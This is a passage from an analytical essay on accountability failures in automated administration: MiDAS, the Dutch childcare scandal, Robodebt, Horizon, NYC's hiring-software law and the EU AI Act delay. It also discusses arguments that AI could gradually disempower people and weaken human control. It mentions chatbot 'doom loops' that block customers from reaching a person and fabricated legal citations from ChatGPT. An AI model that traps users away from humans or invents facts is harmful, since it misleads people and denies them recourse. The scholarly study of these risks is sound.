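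A higher and better-known error rate, 93 per cent, comes from an earlier, partial review. The state re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Neither figure means that everyone cleared of fraud had claimed correctly. The agency says that in most of the cases it reversed in the later review, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The state could fairly ask for that money back, but not add a fraud penalty. The table also doesn't prove that investigators halved the errors, because the agency didn't assign them cases at random.

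There is some support for Levi here too. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state fund that receives penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the budget. That doesn't show that anyone kept MiDAS running for the money, but a state has less reason to look for its mistakes when it profits from them.

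Journalists, a lawsuit and a member of Congress eventually got the agency to stop issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015, which the appeals system had not done. The following April, the state's auditor general was still urging the agency to explain to people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). By 2019 the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents, according to State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

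Damages took longer. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and the court approved the settlement in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. Many victims could not share in it. The state's Supreme Court had limited the class to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, because claimants had only six months to act after the first seizure (State of Michigan, 2022). That gave little time to people who may never have seen the accusation.

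Accountability seems to have eroded in Michigan, where claimants could appeal before the state adopted MiDAS and kept that right afterward, but it became less useful. Proving this would require an error rate for the years before October 2013, the earliest date the state's reviews cover.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare allowances. Officials received clear warnings but did not stop. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) presents the scandal as a case of software closing a feedback channel. A model scored applications for risk, partly on nationality, and high scores led to strict enforcement and debt collection. Caseworkers could in theory clear parents after reading their files, but Niu argues that the score created a presumption of guilt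 that parents could not overcome, because it obscured evidence in their favour.

The software explains only part of the scandal. The authority introduced the model only in 2013, and many of the worst cases began when human investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to its customers. The authority also read the law so harshly that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the fees lost the whole year's allowance, so a shortfall of a few hundred euros could become a debt of tens of thousands. Because this rule also ruined parents who really had made a small mistake, the scandal has no error rate as simple as Michigan's.

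In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not act on the memo, and the public learned about it only in 2020. In August 2017 the national ombudsman published a critical report on 232 families from the same investigation. Parents who went to court mostly lost, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. After years of work by journalists and a few members of parliament, an inquiry committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The government had estimated that about 26,000 parents were wronged, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000.

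Davies's account fits the parents' experience, since the staff they could reach had little power to help. It fits the managers' behaviour less well, because they had a lawyer's memo and an ombudsman's report, and they worked for politicians who had demanded a crackdown after news reports of organised benefit fraud in 2013. Harm also continued after warnings had arrived in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, so connecting people to those in charge is evidently not enough.

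### Two complaints in two years

Michigan and the Netherlands damaged channels that people already had, while New York City set out to create a new one. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers who use software to screen candidates must pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law.

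New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's law on hiring software, received two complaints in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). For an audit of the department's work published in December 2025, staff of the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, tested the complaints line by making 12 calls to 311, the city's general hotline. Three calls reached the right department. Operators sent eight to the state labour department and told one caller to take the matter up with the employer. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring software, so the department could not have found them later by searching its records.

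Misrouted calls probably don't explain the small number of complaints by themselves. If only a quarter of real complaints got through, the two received would imply that about eight were made. Twelve calls is a small sample, but even if only one in twenty got through, that would imply only about 40 complaints in two years, in a city of more than eight million people. It seems more likely that most rejected candidates didn't know that software had scored them, or that the city had a law about it. Candidates can learn from a notice on a job page that the employer uses a tool, but not that the tool is why they were rejected.

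The department did carry out one police patrol, in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, when it reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies. It found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

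Auditors found 17 potential violations in the same documents where the agency found one, which is good evidence that the agency's review was weak. We can infer less from this about employers in general. No court or agency has confirmed the 17 violations, and all 32 companies came from lists of those that had published an audit, which would leave out any company that ignored the law altogether.

The department told the auditors that its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare. Without knowing the reason, it cannot tell whether employers are obeying the law or people haven't heard of it.

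The audit describes a channel that apparently never worked, so it doesn't show erosion. The department has since changed considerably under a new mayor and commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a proposed rule that companies cannot escape liability by blaming their technology. A September 2026 settlement with the delivery company DoorDash provides for a platform that workers can use to send trip information directly to the department. In October the department proposed a rule against customer-service "doom loops", in which a chatbot keeps a customer from reaching a person. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) says companies would have to offer a one-step transfer to a human, or instructions for reaching one. A doom loop is close to a pure accountability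 sink, and regulators rarely propose banning one. None of these changes yet shows that the line for hiring complaints works better.

### What lawsuits pick up and audits miss

Local Law 144 is an example of risk regulation, which requires companies to assess and reduce a technology's dangers, usually before anyone has been hurt. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that American and European lawmakers have converged on this approach to AI, and that the version they usually choose lacks the feedback of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation.

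Someone who has been hurt can sue without a regulator agreeing that the harm matters. If the case survives its early stages, the company has to hand over documents. A judge then decides whether the company took enough care, and any damages give it and its competitors a reason to behave differently. The standard of care can change as new kinds of injury come before the courts. In a risk assessment, by contrast, the company predicts which harms might occur and measures those. People who suffer a harm the company didn't predict may have no way to get it added to the assessment.

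New York's bias audits show the problem on a small scale. They compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. An applicant whom the tool marks down because of a disability may have a claim under other discrimination laws, but she will find nothing in the audit to support it.

Kaminski also objects that under risk regulation, regulators tend to assume that people will use the technology and consider only how to fix it. This approach deals poorly with harms that are hard to count, and usually does not compensate the injured. She distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation, which arrange accountability differently. American environmental law, for instance, uses assessments partly for democratic oversight, whereas the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, is closer to a manual for company managers. So lawmakers who prefer risk regulation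 still have some choice about who gets heard.

Kaminski's argument is legal rather than empirical, and lawsuits can be slow. Bauserman sued in Michigan in 2015, and the state's highest court did not decide until 2022 that he could seek damages. Proving who caused an injury is even harder when many businesses contribute to one AI system, and Kaminski acknowledges that AI arguably presents difficulties for traditional liability. But Bauserman's lawsuit forced the state to respond, and he did not need the agency's invitation to file it. The POWER Act, a proposal New York's mayor announced in October 2026, would add a similar channel by letting individuals, workers and small businesses sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and letting nonprofits sue on behalf of the public.

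### Who has to report, and who is allowed to

Regulators can also require companies to report bad news themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two if it has badly disrupted critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that discriminates could count. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority.

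The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most capable systems. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office must also accept reports from the public. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report. Both laws cover events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, but not an AI system wrongly turning down a tenant or job applicant.

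SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and update the employee every month on what they are doing about the report. It would have been harder for Palmen's memo to disappear if the Dutch tax authority had owed its lawyers monthly updates. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. An engineer on another team who notices the same problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a broader group, including contractors and job applicants, and entitles them to a response within three months.

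It is too early to know whether these laws work. California has to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027. Until then, the laws show only what companies must disclose, not what they notice or admit. Most of the duties fall on the company, which has to recognise an incident before it can report it and may face a penalty or bad publicity for reporting it. Aviation authorities have dealt with this disincentive by partly protecting pilots who report their own errors.

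### Who was in the room in Brussels

When lawmakers revise a rule, the people they hear from are not necessarily those the rule protects. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, counted Commission meetings in 2025 and found that 69 per cent were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. A campaigner said that all but one of the 11 or 12 participants in one consultation came from industry. In another session, the organisers polled participants on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry".

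The count comes from opponents of the revision, and meetings are a rough measure of influence. Businesses also had information that the Commission needed. The European Parliament's lead negotiator, Michael McNamara, accepted that overlapping rules can be hard for companies to manage. But a company can estimate its compliance costs before a rule takes effect, when job applicants cannot yet describe the harms it would prevent. A consultation that asks only which provisions are burdensome will therefore miss those harms.

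The delay could also permanently deprive some people of grounds for a complaint. By April 2026 both Parliament and the member states' governments favoured postponing the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. The Act generally doesn't apply to systems already on the market when those duties take effect unless someone significantly changes them, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. A job applicant rejected by such a system could still write to the national authority, but could hardly claim a breach of the Act if its duties didn't apply to the company.

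### When nobody inside notices

Palmen could warn her managers because she had read the files and recognised what was wrong. If officials come to rely on AI systems to read the files for them, fewer people may be able to write such a memo.

Niu calls this procedural drift, a series of small changes in what information reaches a decision-maker, how options are prepared and what counts as good performance. Niu compares it to imperial China after 1380, when the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister. The paperwork was more than one man could handle, so secretaries began attaching to each document a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve the reply with a stroke of red ink, but to reject it he had to work through the matter himself, so the secretaries made most of the decisions even though he kept the right to decide.

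Suppose a welfare caseworker handles 30 files a day with an AI system that summarises each one and drafts a decision. Approving a draft takes her five minutes, or two and a half hours for all 30. Checking each draft against the original documents, such as payslips, would take 40 minutes, or 20 hours in total, so she can't check them all. If she overrides the system and is wrong, the mistake is hers, but if she follows it she can blame the software. After a year or two she has stopped opening the payslips, so she doesn't notice when a summary leaves one out and can't report it.

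Parts of this rest on data. Niu cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues from 1999, in which people tended to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicted it, though the automation was far simpler than today's. Michigan's figures are consistent with the idea, since the agency later reversed 44 per cent of the findings that had gone from the computer to an investigator. But the investigators may simply have had the same bad information as the computer. Niu also gives the example of an American lawyer who filed a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had invented. He trusted the draft, but his opponents looked up the cases and the judge fined him, which suggests that deference inside an office does less damage when somebody outside has a reason to check.

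Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024. Those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu attributes this to such governments dealing with failures internally, so the public seldom hears of them, but they may also just have fewer failures. Public incident records cannot show which explanation is right. That would require reviews in several countries that check the decisions themselves, as Michigan's did. Niu presents the comparison only as a test of whether the theory is plausible.

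The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that courts, universities and the press adapt because the people in them work together, take intellectual risks and challenge the way things are done. They call AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" because these systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another. For example, a junior lawyer who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague may get a good answer, but the colleague never hears the question or learns that the firm's usual approach is causing trouble.

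In a reply whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to be, when real courts and newspapers often fall well short, and that they should also consider where AI might help. That is a strong objection to the word "destroy", since Dutch courts, for example, rejected parents' appeals for years without using a chatbot. It is a weaker objection to the narrower worry that colleagues will stop talking to each other. An office could test that worry by recording how often staff question or overrule a draft before and after it introduces an AI system.

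## Why do failures persist after they are known?

Sandra Palmen's memo reached managers who could have acted on it, yet the Dutch parents waited years for redress. A failure like this is entrenched, meaning that reversing it has become expensive, unlawful or politically difficult, so the people in charge may find it easier to carry on even when they know what is wrong.

Two of the best-documented cases involve software much simpler than modern AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on little more than division, and the Horizon system in British post offices was an accounting program. Budgets, contracts and legal rules were the main obstacles to correcting them, and these also apply to AI systems.

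### Robodebt, from first warning to refund

Australia's unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. In 2014, officials at the Department of Human Services proposed looking for overpayments by averaging a person's yearly income from tax records over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no wages. Her yearly income is A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. The software treats her as having hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits, so she has to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

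Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in late 2014 that this method might not be lawful under the existing legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 omitted this legal problem. By the end of 2016 the scheme was sending about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as officials had previously handled in a year, and many people began to complain.

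The national ombudsman investigated the scheme and reported in April 2017. He criticised how the department treated people but did not rule on whether averaging was legal, and ministers then cited his report to defend the scheme. A royal commission later found that the two departments had misled his investigation.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. He decided several more cases the same way that year. The department did not appeal. An appeal would have taken the question to a more public forum. The tribunal's decisions at that level were private and did not bind the department in other cases, so the department could accept each loss and keep using the method on everyone else.

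In August 2018 a law firm told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that raising debts from averages was unlawful, and the department never asked the firm to finalise it. Victoria Legal Aid took a client's case to the Federal Court in early 2019. The government cancelled her debt, which left the court little to decide, so Legal Aid brought another case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. The government now had to defend the method before a court whose ruling would be public, so it asked its Solicitor-General for an opinion. He advised in September 2019 that the method was unlawful. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone on 19 November, conceded Amato's case eight days later, and announced refunds in May 2020.

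About five and a half years had passed since the first legal warning. The government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The royal commission heard from the mothers of young men who had died by suicide after receiving debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

### What it costs to stop

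People often attribute the persistence of known failures to sunk costs, the money an organisation has already spent and can't recover. Suppose a council has spent £40 million on a benefits system that wrongly withholds £4 million a year from people who are entitled to it. The £40 million is gone either way, so it should not affect whether the council replaces the system, but the officials who approved the spending may not want to admit that they wasted it. The further £25 million that a replacement would cost is a legitimate reason to hesitate.

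If the council admits the error, it must also repay the money it has withheld from claimants. On top of the £25 million, it would owe them £4 million after one year and £20 million after five. Admitting the failure therefore becomes more expensive the longer it lasts, and claimants go without the money in the meantime. This effect was probably strong in Robodebt. The government had counted more than A$1 billion of expected savings in its budgets, so stopping would have left a gap in its accounts as well as a large bill for refunds.

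Social scientists use the term path dependence for the way past decisions limit present ones. In a standard example, British railway companies had built lines of different widths before the Gauge Act of 1846 largely settled which width new lines would use. After that, anyone who preferred another width had to justify relaying track and replacing trains. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes this kind of lock-in less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, routines, governance arrangements and the need to coordinate with others. Governments can face the same difficulty with administrative reforms. Andrew Peterson finds that a later government may only partly undo them.

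Lock-in can be useful, because a country needs its trains to fit its tracks. It becomes an accountability problem when the people who would bear the burden of a change can reject it and the people harmed by the failure cannot overrule them.

### Horizon and its supplier

Horizon began in 1996 as a joint project to pay welfare benefits by card and computerise post office accounts. The government abandoned the benefit card in 1999 after long delays, but the Post Office kept the accounting system, which was supplied by ICL, a company owned by Fujitsu. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. But in practice the Post Office expected them to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed.

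The Post Office depended on Fujitsu for evidence as well as repairs. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records, charged for some of the extracts the Post Office requested, and supplied witnesses for the Post Office's prosecutions. Fujitsu engineers could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. A subpostmaster who blamed the software therefore needed evidence from a company with a strong interest in defending it.

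The Post Office prosecuted 736 subpostmasters over 15 years, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. Many more paid for shortfalls that did not exist or lost their businesses. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress and that at least 13 may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. Some of the events below come from *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* in Computer Weekly, the magazine that first exposed the scandal.

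| Date | What people learned | What those in charge did |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Subpostmasters report shortfalls that they can't explain | The Post Office tells many of them to pay |
| 2003–04 | An expert in a county court case reports that Horizon looks defective | The Post Office settles the case and keeps prosecuting others |
| May 2009 | Computer Weekly publishes the stories of seven subpostmasters | The Post Office insists that Horizon is sound |
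| July 2013 | A barrister warns the Post Office that its main Fujitsu witness had not told courts about known bugs | The Post Office does not give the advice to people already convicted |
| 2015 | Second Sight, the investigators hired to review Horizon, have raised serious doubts about the prosecutions | The Post Office dismisses them and ends its mediation scheme |
| December 2019 | The High Court finds that bugs could have caused the shortfalls | The Post Office settles with 555 claimants for £57.75 million |
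| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions because the Post Office had withheld evidence | Most other victims still have to appeal one by one |
| January 2024 | A television drama brings the story to millions of viewers | The government promises legislation, and in May Parliament quashes hundreds of convictions |

The July 2013 warning is the most damaging to the Post Office because its own lawyer told it that its evidence was unsafe. If it had disclosed the problem, people it had sent to prison could have appealed. It later spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the subpostmasters in court. That spending is easier to understand as an attempt to avoid liability for a decade of prosecutions than as an attempt to find out whether Horizon worked.

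The 555 claimants got to court because an outside investor paid for their case, and legal and funding costs took most of the settlement. Their victory established that the software was unreliable but did not clear everyone the software had helped to convict. Parliament did that more than four years later, and only after a television drama had provoked public anger.

The Post Office was also defending Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks in the 1990s. According to Parallel Parliament's *Committee (2nd Day)* (2026), Lord Beamish recalled that a subpostmistress, June Tooby, had explained to a judge why Capture was wrong, but the judge dismissed the idea. In March 2026, Beamish said, the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal.

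### The presumption that the computer was right

A change in English law made it easier for prosecutors to rely on Horizon. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone using computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, on the advice of the Law Commission, just as the Post Office was installing Horizon. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had asked for the repeal to make its prosecutions easier.

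Since then, under the common law, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). A prosecutor can therefore show the jury a Horizon record with £20,000 missing, without first proving that Horizon works. To challenge the record, the subpostmaster needs some evidence of a fault, and that evidence is in error logs held by the Post Office and Fujitsu. If she can't say which fault she is looking for, the prosecutor may dismiss her request as a fishing expedition, leaving the jury to decide without the logs whether she stole the money. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* likewise says that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available to someone outside the system.

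The Law Commission favoured a presumption that computers work properly because computer use was spreading and courts were spending time on formal proof that machines worked when nobody seriously doubted it. But a presumption that suits a simple device may not suit a complicated system. A breath tester measures one thing, and an officer can check it against a known sample, whereas the Post Office's Horizon system connected thousands of branches and had faults that appeared only in particular circumstances.

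Keeping section 69 might not have prevented the subpostmasters' convictions. Before its repeal, courts often accepted fairly brief testimony that a computer was working. Fujitsu's witness, who testified at the 2010 trial after which Seema Misra was sent to prison, would presumably have supplied it. Prosecutors also had a separate duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and the Post Office broke it. The presumption made convictions easier, but honest disclosure could still have prevented many of them.

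The presumption has remained in place despite repeated warnings. Law Gazette reports that nine experts warned the government about it in November 2020, after a justice minister asked for their views. In 2022 the ministry said it had no plans for a review, according to Global Relay's *Law on computer evidence must change*. In 2024 ministers from both main parties opposed change on almost identical grounds, saying that nearly every criminal case involves computer evidence and that a new rule would cause delays. The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron replied that evidence so common needed more scrutiny. She described nurses at a Welsh hospital who had faced trial for falsifying patient records. The case collapsed when it emerged that a visiting engineer had wiped the data they were accused of failing to collect.

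The ministry finally asked for evidence on the subject between January and April 2025. In early 2026 peers tried to remove the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. Their second attempt would have let a court admit disputed computer evidence only if it was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March, after meetings with the minister, Baroness Levitt. Lord Arbuthnot had left his own meeting believing she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

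New procedural rules could help a good deal if they gave defendants early access to error logs, but as Arbuthnot noted, they would leave the presumption in place. He also cited a letter from the minister on other countries' practice. In Germany, for instance, systems must pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output, and German courts still function. That is reasonable evidence against the claim that English courts couldn't cope, though the two countries' trial procedures differ in other ways. If the 1999 repeal had come with an expiry date, Parliament would have had to justify renewing it after the first complaints about Horizon.

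### When paperwork counts as proof

Courts can also let a failure persist by trusting an organisation's procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened with employment discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as good practice. Judges with no other clear standard began to treat these measures as evidence that an employer was obeying the law.

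Edelman called such measures symbolic structures. They may work well or do nothing at all, and the danger comes when a court doesn't check which. Suppose a hospital repeatedly passes over a Black nurse for promotion. She complains to its equal opportunity officer, who treats the matter as a personality clash and suggests mediation. When Edelman and her colleagues interviewed people who handled such complaints, they found that many recast discrimination as poor management or a personal conflict. If the nurse later sues, the hospital can present its policy and the procedure that failed to deal with her complaint as evidence of good faith.

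To find out how often judges accepted this, Edelman and four colleagues (2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who only mentioned such a structure, those who treated it as relevant and those who deferred to it, meaning they inferred compliance from its existence without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period and was more likely when plaintiffs had little power.

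People settle most disputes or never bring them to court, so published opinions omit them and the study can't show how often symbolic compliance defeats a good claim. Some compliance measures also work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) compared the records of 708 American workplaces and found that diversity training did little to bring more women and Black people into management, while making specific staff responsible for the results did more. Edelman complained that judges often didn't try to distinguish effective measures from symbolic ones, which findings like these could help them do.

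Something similar could happen with AI. Colorado's 2024 Act, which the state replaced before it took effect, would have presumed that companies had used reasonable care if they followed its procedures. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows officially recognised technical standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. Authorities can still show that a system breaks the rules, and companies need to know what is expected of them. But if a standard mainly requires documentation, a hiring tool could reject qualified people even though its maker has all the required documents. Courts have not yet decided enough AI compliance cases to show whether judges will look beyond the documentation.

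### Systems already on the market

By the summer of 2026, many of those European standards didn't exist yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which include managing risks, checking training data, keeping records and arranging human oversight. The regulation took effect on 27 July, less than a week before most of these duties were due to apply.

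| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and staff evaluation | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission, which proposed the delay, argued that companies could not reasonably comply without standards and guidance. Lawmakers accepted this and added in the regulation's preamble that member states had been late in setting up supervisory authorities. The argument is serious because a small company building a hiring tool would have had to guess what adequate data checks looked like, and perhaps pay for them again once the standard appeared. Other duties still began in August 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). For example, a job applicant must now be told when she is talking to a recruitment chatbot.

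The critics worry mainly about how the delay interacts with Article 111 of the Act, which exempts systems already on the market when the duties start unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption was in the original Act, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify hiring software for it. The new regulation also clarifies that the exemption covers a type and model rather than a single copy. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore still sell identical copies in 2030 without meeting the new requirements.

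Soares reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole" in April 2026. Lagodinsky expected companies to hurry their riskiest systems to market, because those carry the most duties. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar prediction that month. Whether a rush happens will depend on what buyers want. A large employer may refuse to buy software that lacks the new safeguards, because the employer can still face claims under discrimination and data protection law.

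The exemption could also discourage repairs. Suppose the vendor discovers that its program marks down applicants who have taken parental leave. Correcting this may require redesigning how the program scores work histories. If the redesign counts as a significant change, the vendor loses the exemption and must meet every requirement for high-risk systems, which it could avoid by leaving the program alone. The effect depends on how authorities and courts interpret "significant". AI products change often, so most exemptions would end within a few years if small changes counted. A more lenient reading would let vendors fix small faults without losing the exemption, but it would also keep old systems outside the rules for much longer.

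Lawmakers could have avoided this gap by giving older systems a later deadline when they postponed the duties. They set one for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030, and another for programs that generate synthetic images, audio or text, which had to start marking their output by 2 December 2026 if they were on the market before August. They set no such deadline for older hiring software used by private employers.

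Some critics think the delay did too little for companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the delay has only given EU lawmakers more time. If she is right, they may face the same pressure to postpone again in late 2027, and each postponement would exempt more systems. Some systems that lawmakers had meant to cover could then remain permanently unaccountable, although this is not strictly erosion, because the duties had never applied.

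### If the state no longer needs its citizens

In both Robodebt and Horizon, correction eventually came because courts, journalists and voters could still put pressure on governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could permanently weaken such pressure. According to the paper, states serve their people partly because of explicit controls such as elections, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, enforce laws, fight and carry out policy. A government that treats these people badly enough risks strikes, tax evasion, refused orders or revolt. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than elections do.

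Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove governments' dependence on their citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, tax revenue comes mainly from the companies that own them, and governments have less reason to educate citizens or keep them content. Automated surveillance and weapons reduce the need for police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. Automated offices employ fewer people who might object to an unlawful scheme, as the Australian lawyers did in 2014. Elections would continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues add that economic power can buy political influence, which can then be used to speed up automation, making the process harder to reverse the longer it goes on. They believe this could lead to a permanent loss of human control, and possibly extinction, without any AI system ever seizing power.

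The closest existing evidence comes from rentier states, countries whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue. The paper cites them as examples of governments that can be less responsive to their citizens because they do not need to tax them. But political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. This suggests that established democracies may hold up better than the paper suggests when governments depend less on their citizens, though oil never replaced Norway's police, civil servants or most of its workers.

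Pensioners are another awkward case for the theory. Most have stopped working, yet governments in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. The two scandals don't fit a simple version of the argument either. The Post Office needed subpostmasters to run its branches and still mistreated them for two decades, while the Australian government stopped Robodebt sooner even though it needed little from people on benefits. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a state's dependence on its citizens protects the whole society, because it sustains courts and a free press that anyone can use. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

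Jedlička's critique, published in August 2026, questions whether the decline would be as smooth as Kulveit and colleagues predict. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse but give little attention to feedback that might slow it, and they largely leave out people who notice that they are losing influence and organise against it. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to Hollywood writers, who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. The European Union, which has a stronger tradition of protecting workers, may also absorb job losses in ways that the United States does not, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

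These objections weaken the claim that disempowerment would follow a single, inevitable path more than they weaken the proposed mechanism. The Luddites lost, and the writers could bargain because studios needed scripts and couldn't yet get good ones from a machine. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove that leverage. They also have a reply to the objection about national differences, since a country that keeps more people in its economy and army may fall behind rivals that don't, and face pressure to copy them. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it.

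Much therefore depends on whether people organise while governments and employers still need them. Protections won then might outlast the bargaining power that produced them, as Norway's institutions survived the arrival of oil money. Researchers could start to test the theory by comparing governments that draw a growing share of revenue from automated industries with similar governments that still rely on taxing wages, and tracking whether the first group becomes slower to correct mistakes that harm ordinary people.

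## Can rules written for accountability be used against it?

Scandals like Robodebt and Horizon usually lead to demands for clearer criteria, more consistent decisions and better records. When a government means well, these reforms make it easier to hold officials to account. But later governments inherit the reforms, and one of those governments may want to escape accountability. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how such a government could learn to abuse its power without visibly breaking the rules. Peterson thinks governments should judge a reform partly by how a hostile successor could use it, but doesn't oppose records or clear rules.

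### How officials learn what will pass

Suppose a tax agency uses an AI system to estimate how likely each proposed audit is to comply with the law. The agency could hardly defend a bare estimate of 73 per cent in court, so it adds cut-off scores, required reasons and standard records. Each proposal then either goes ahead or gets a flag that delays or blocks it. Peterson calls the boundary between these two outcomes the "alignment surface", which does not use "alignment" in the broad sense common in AI safety.

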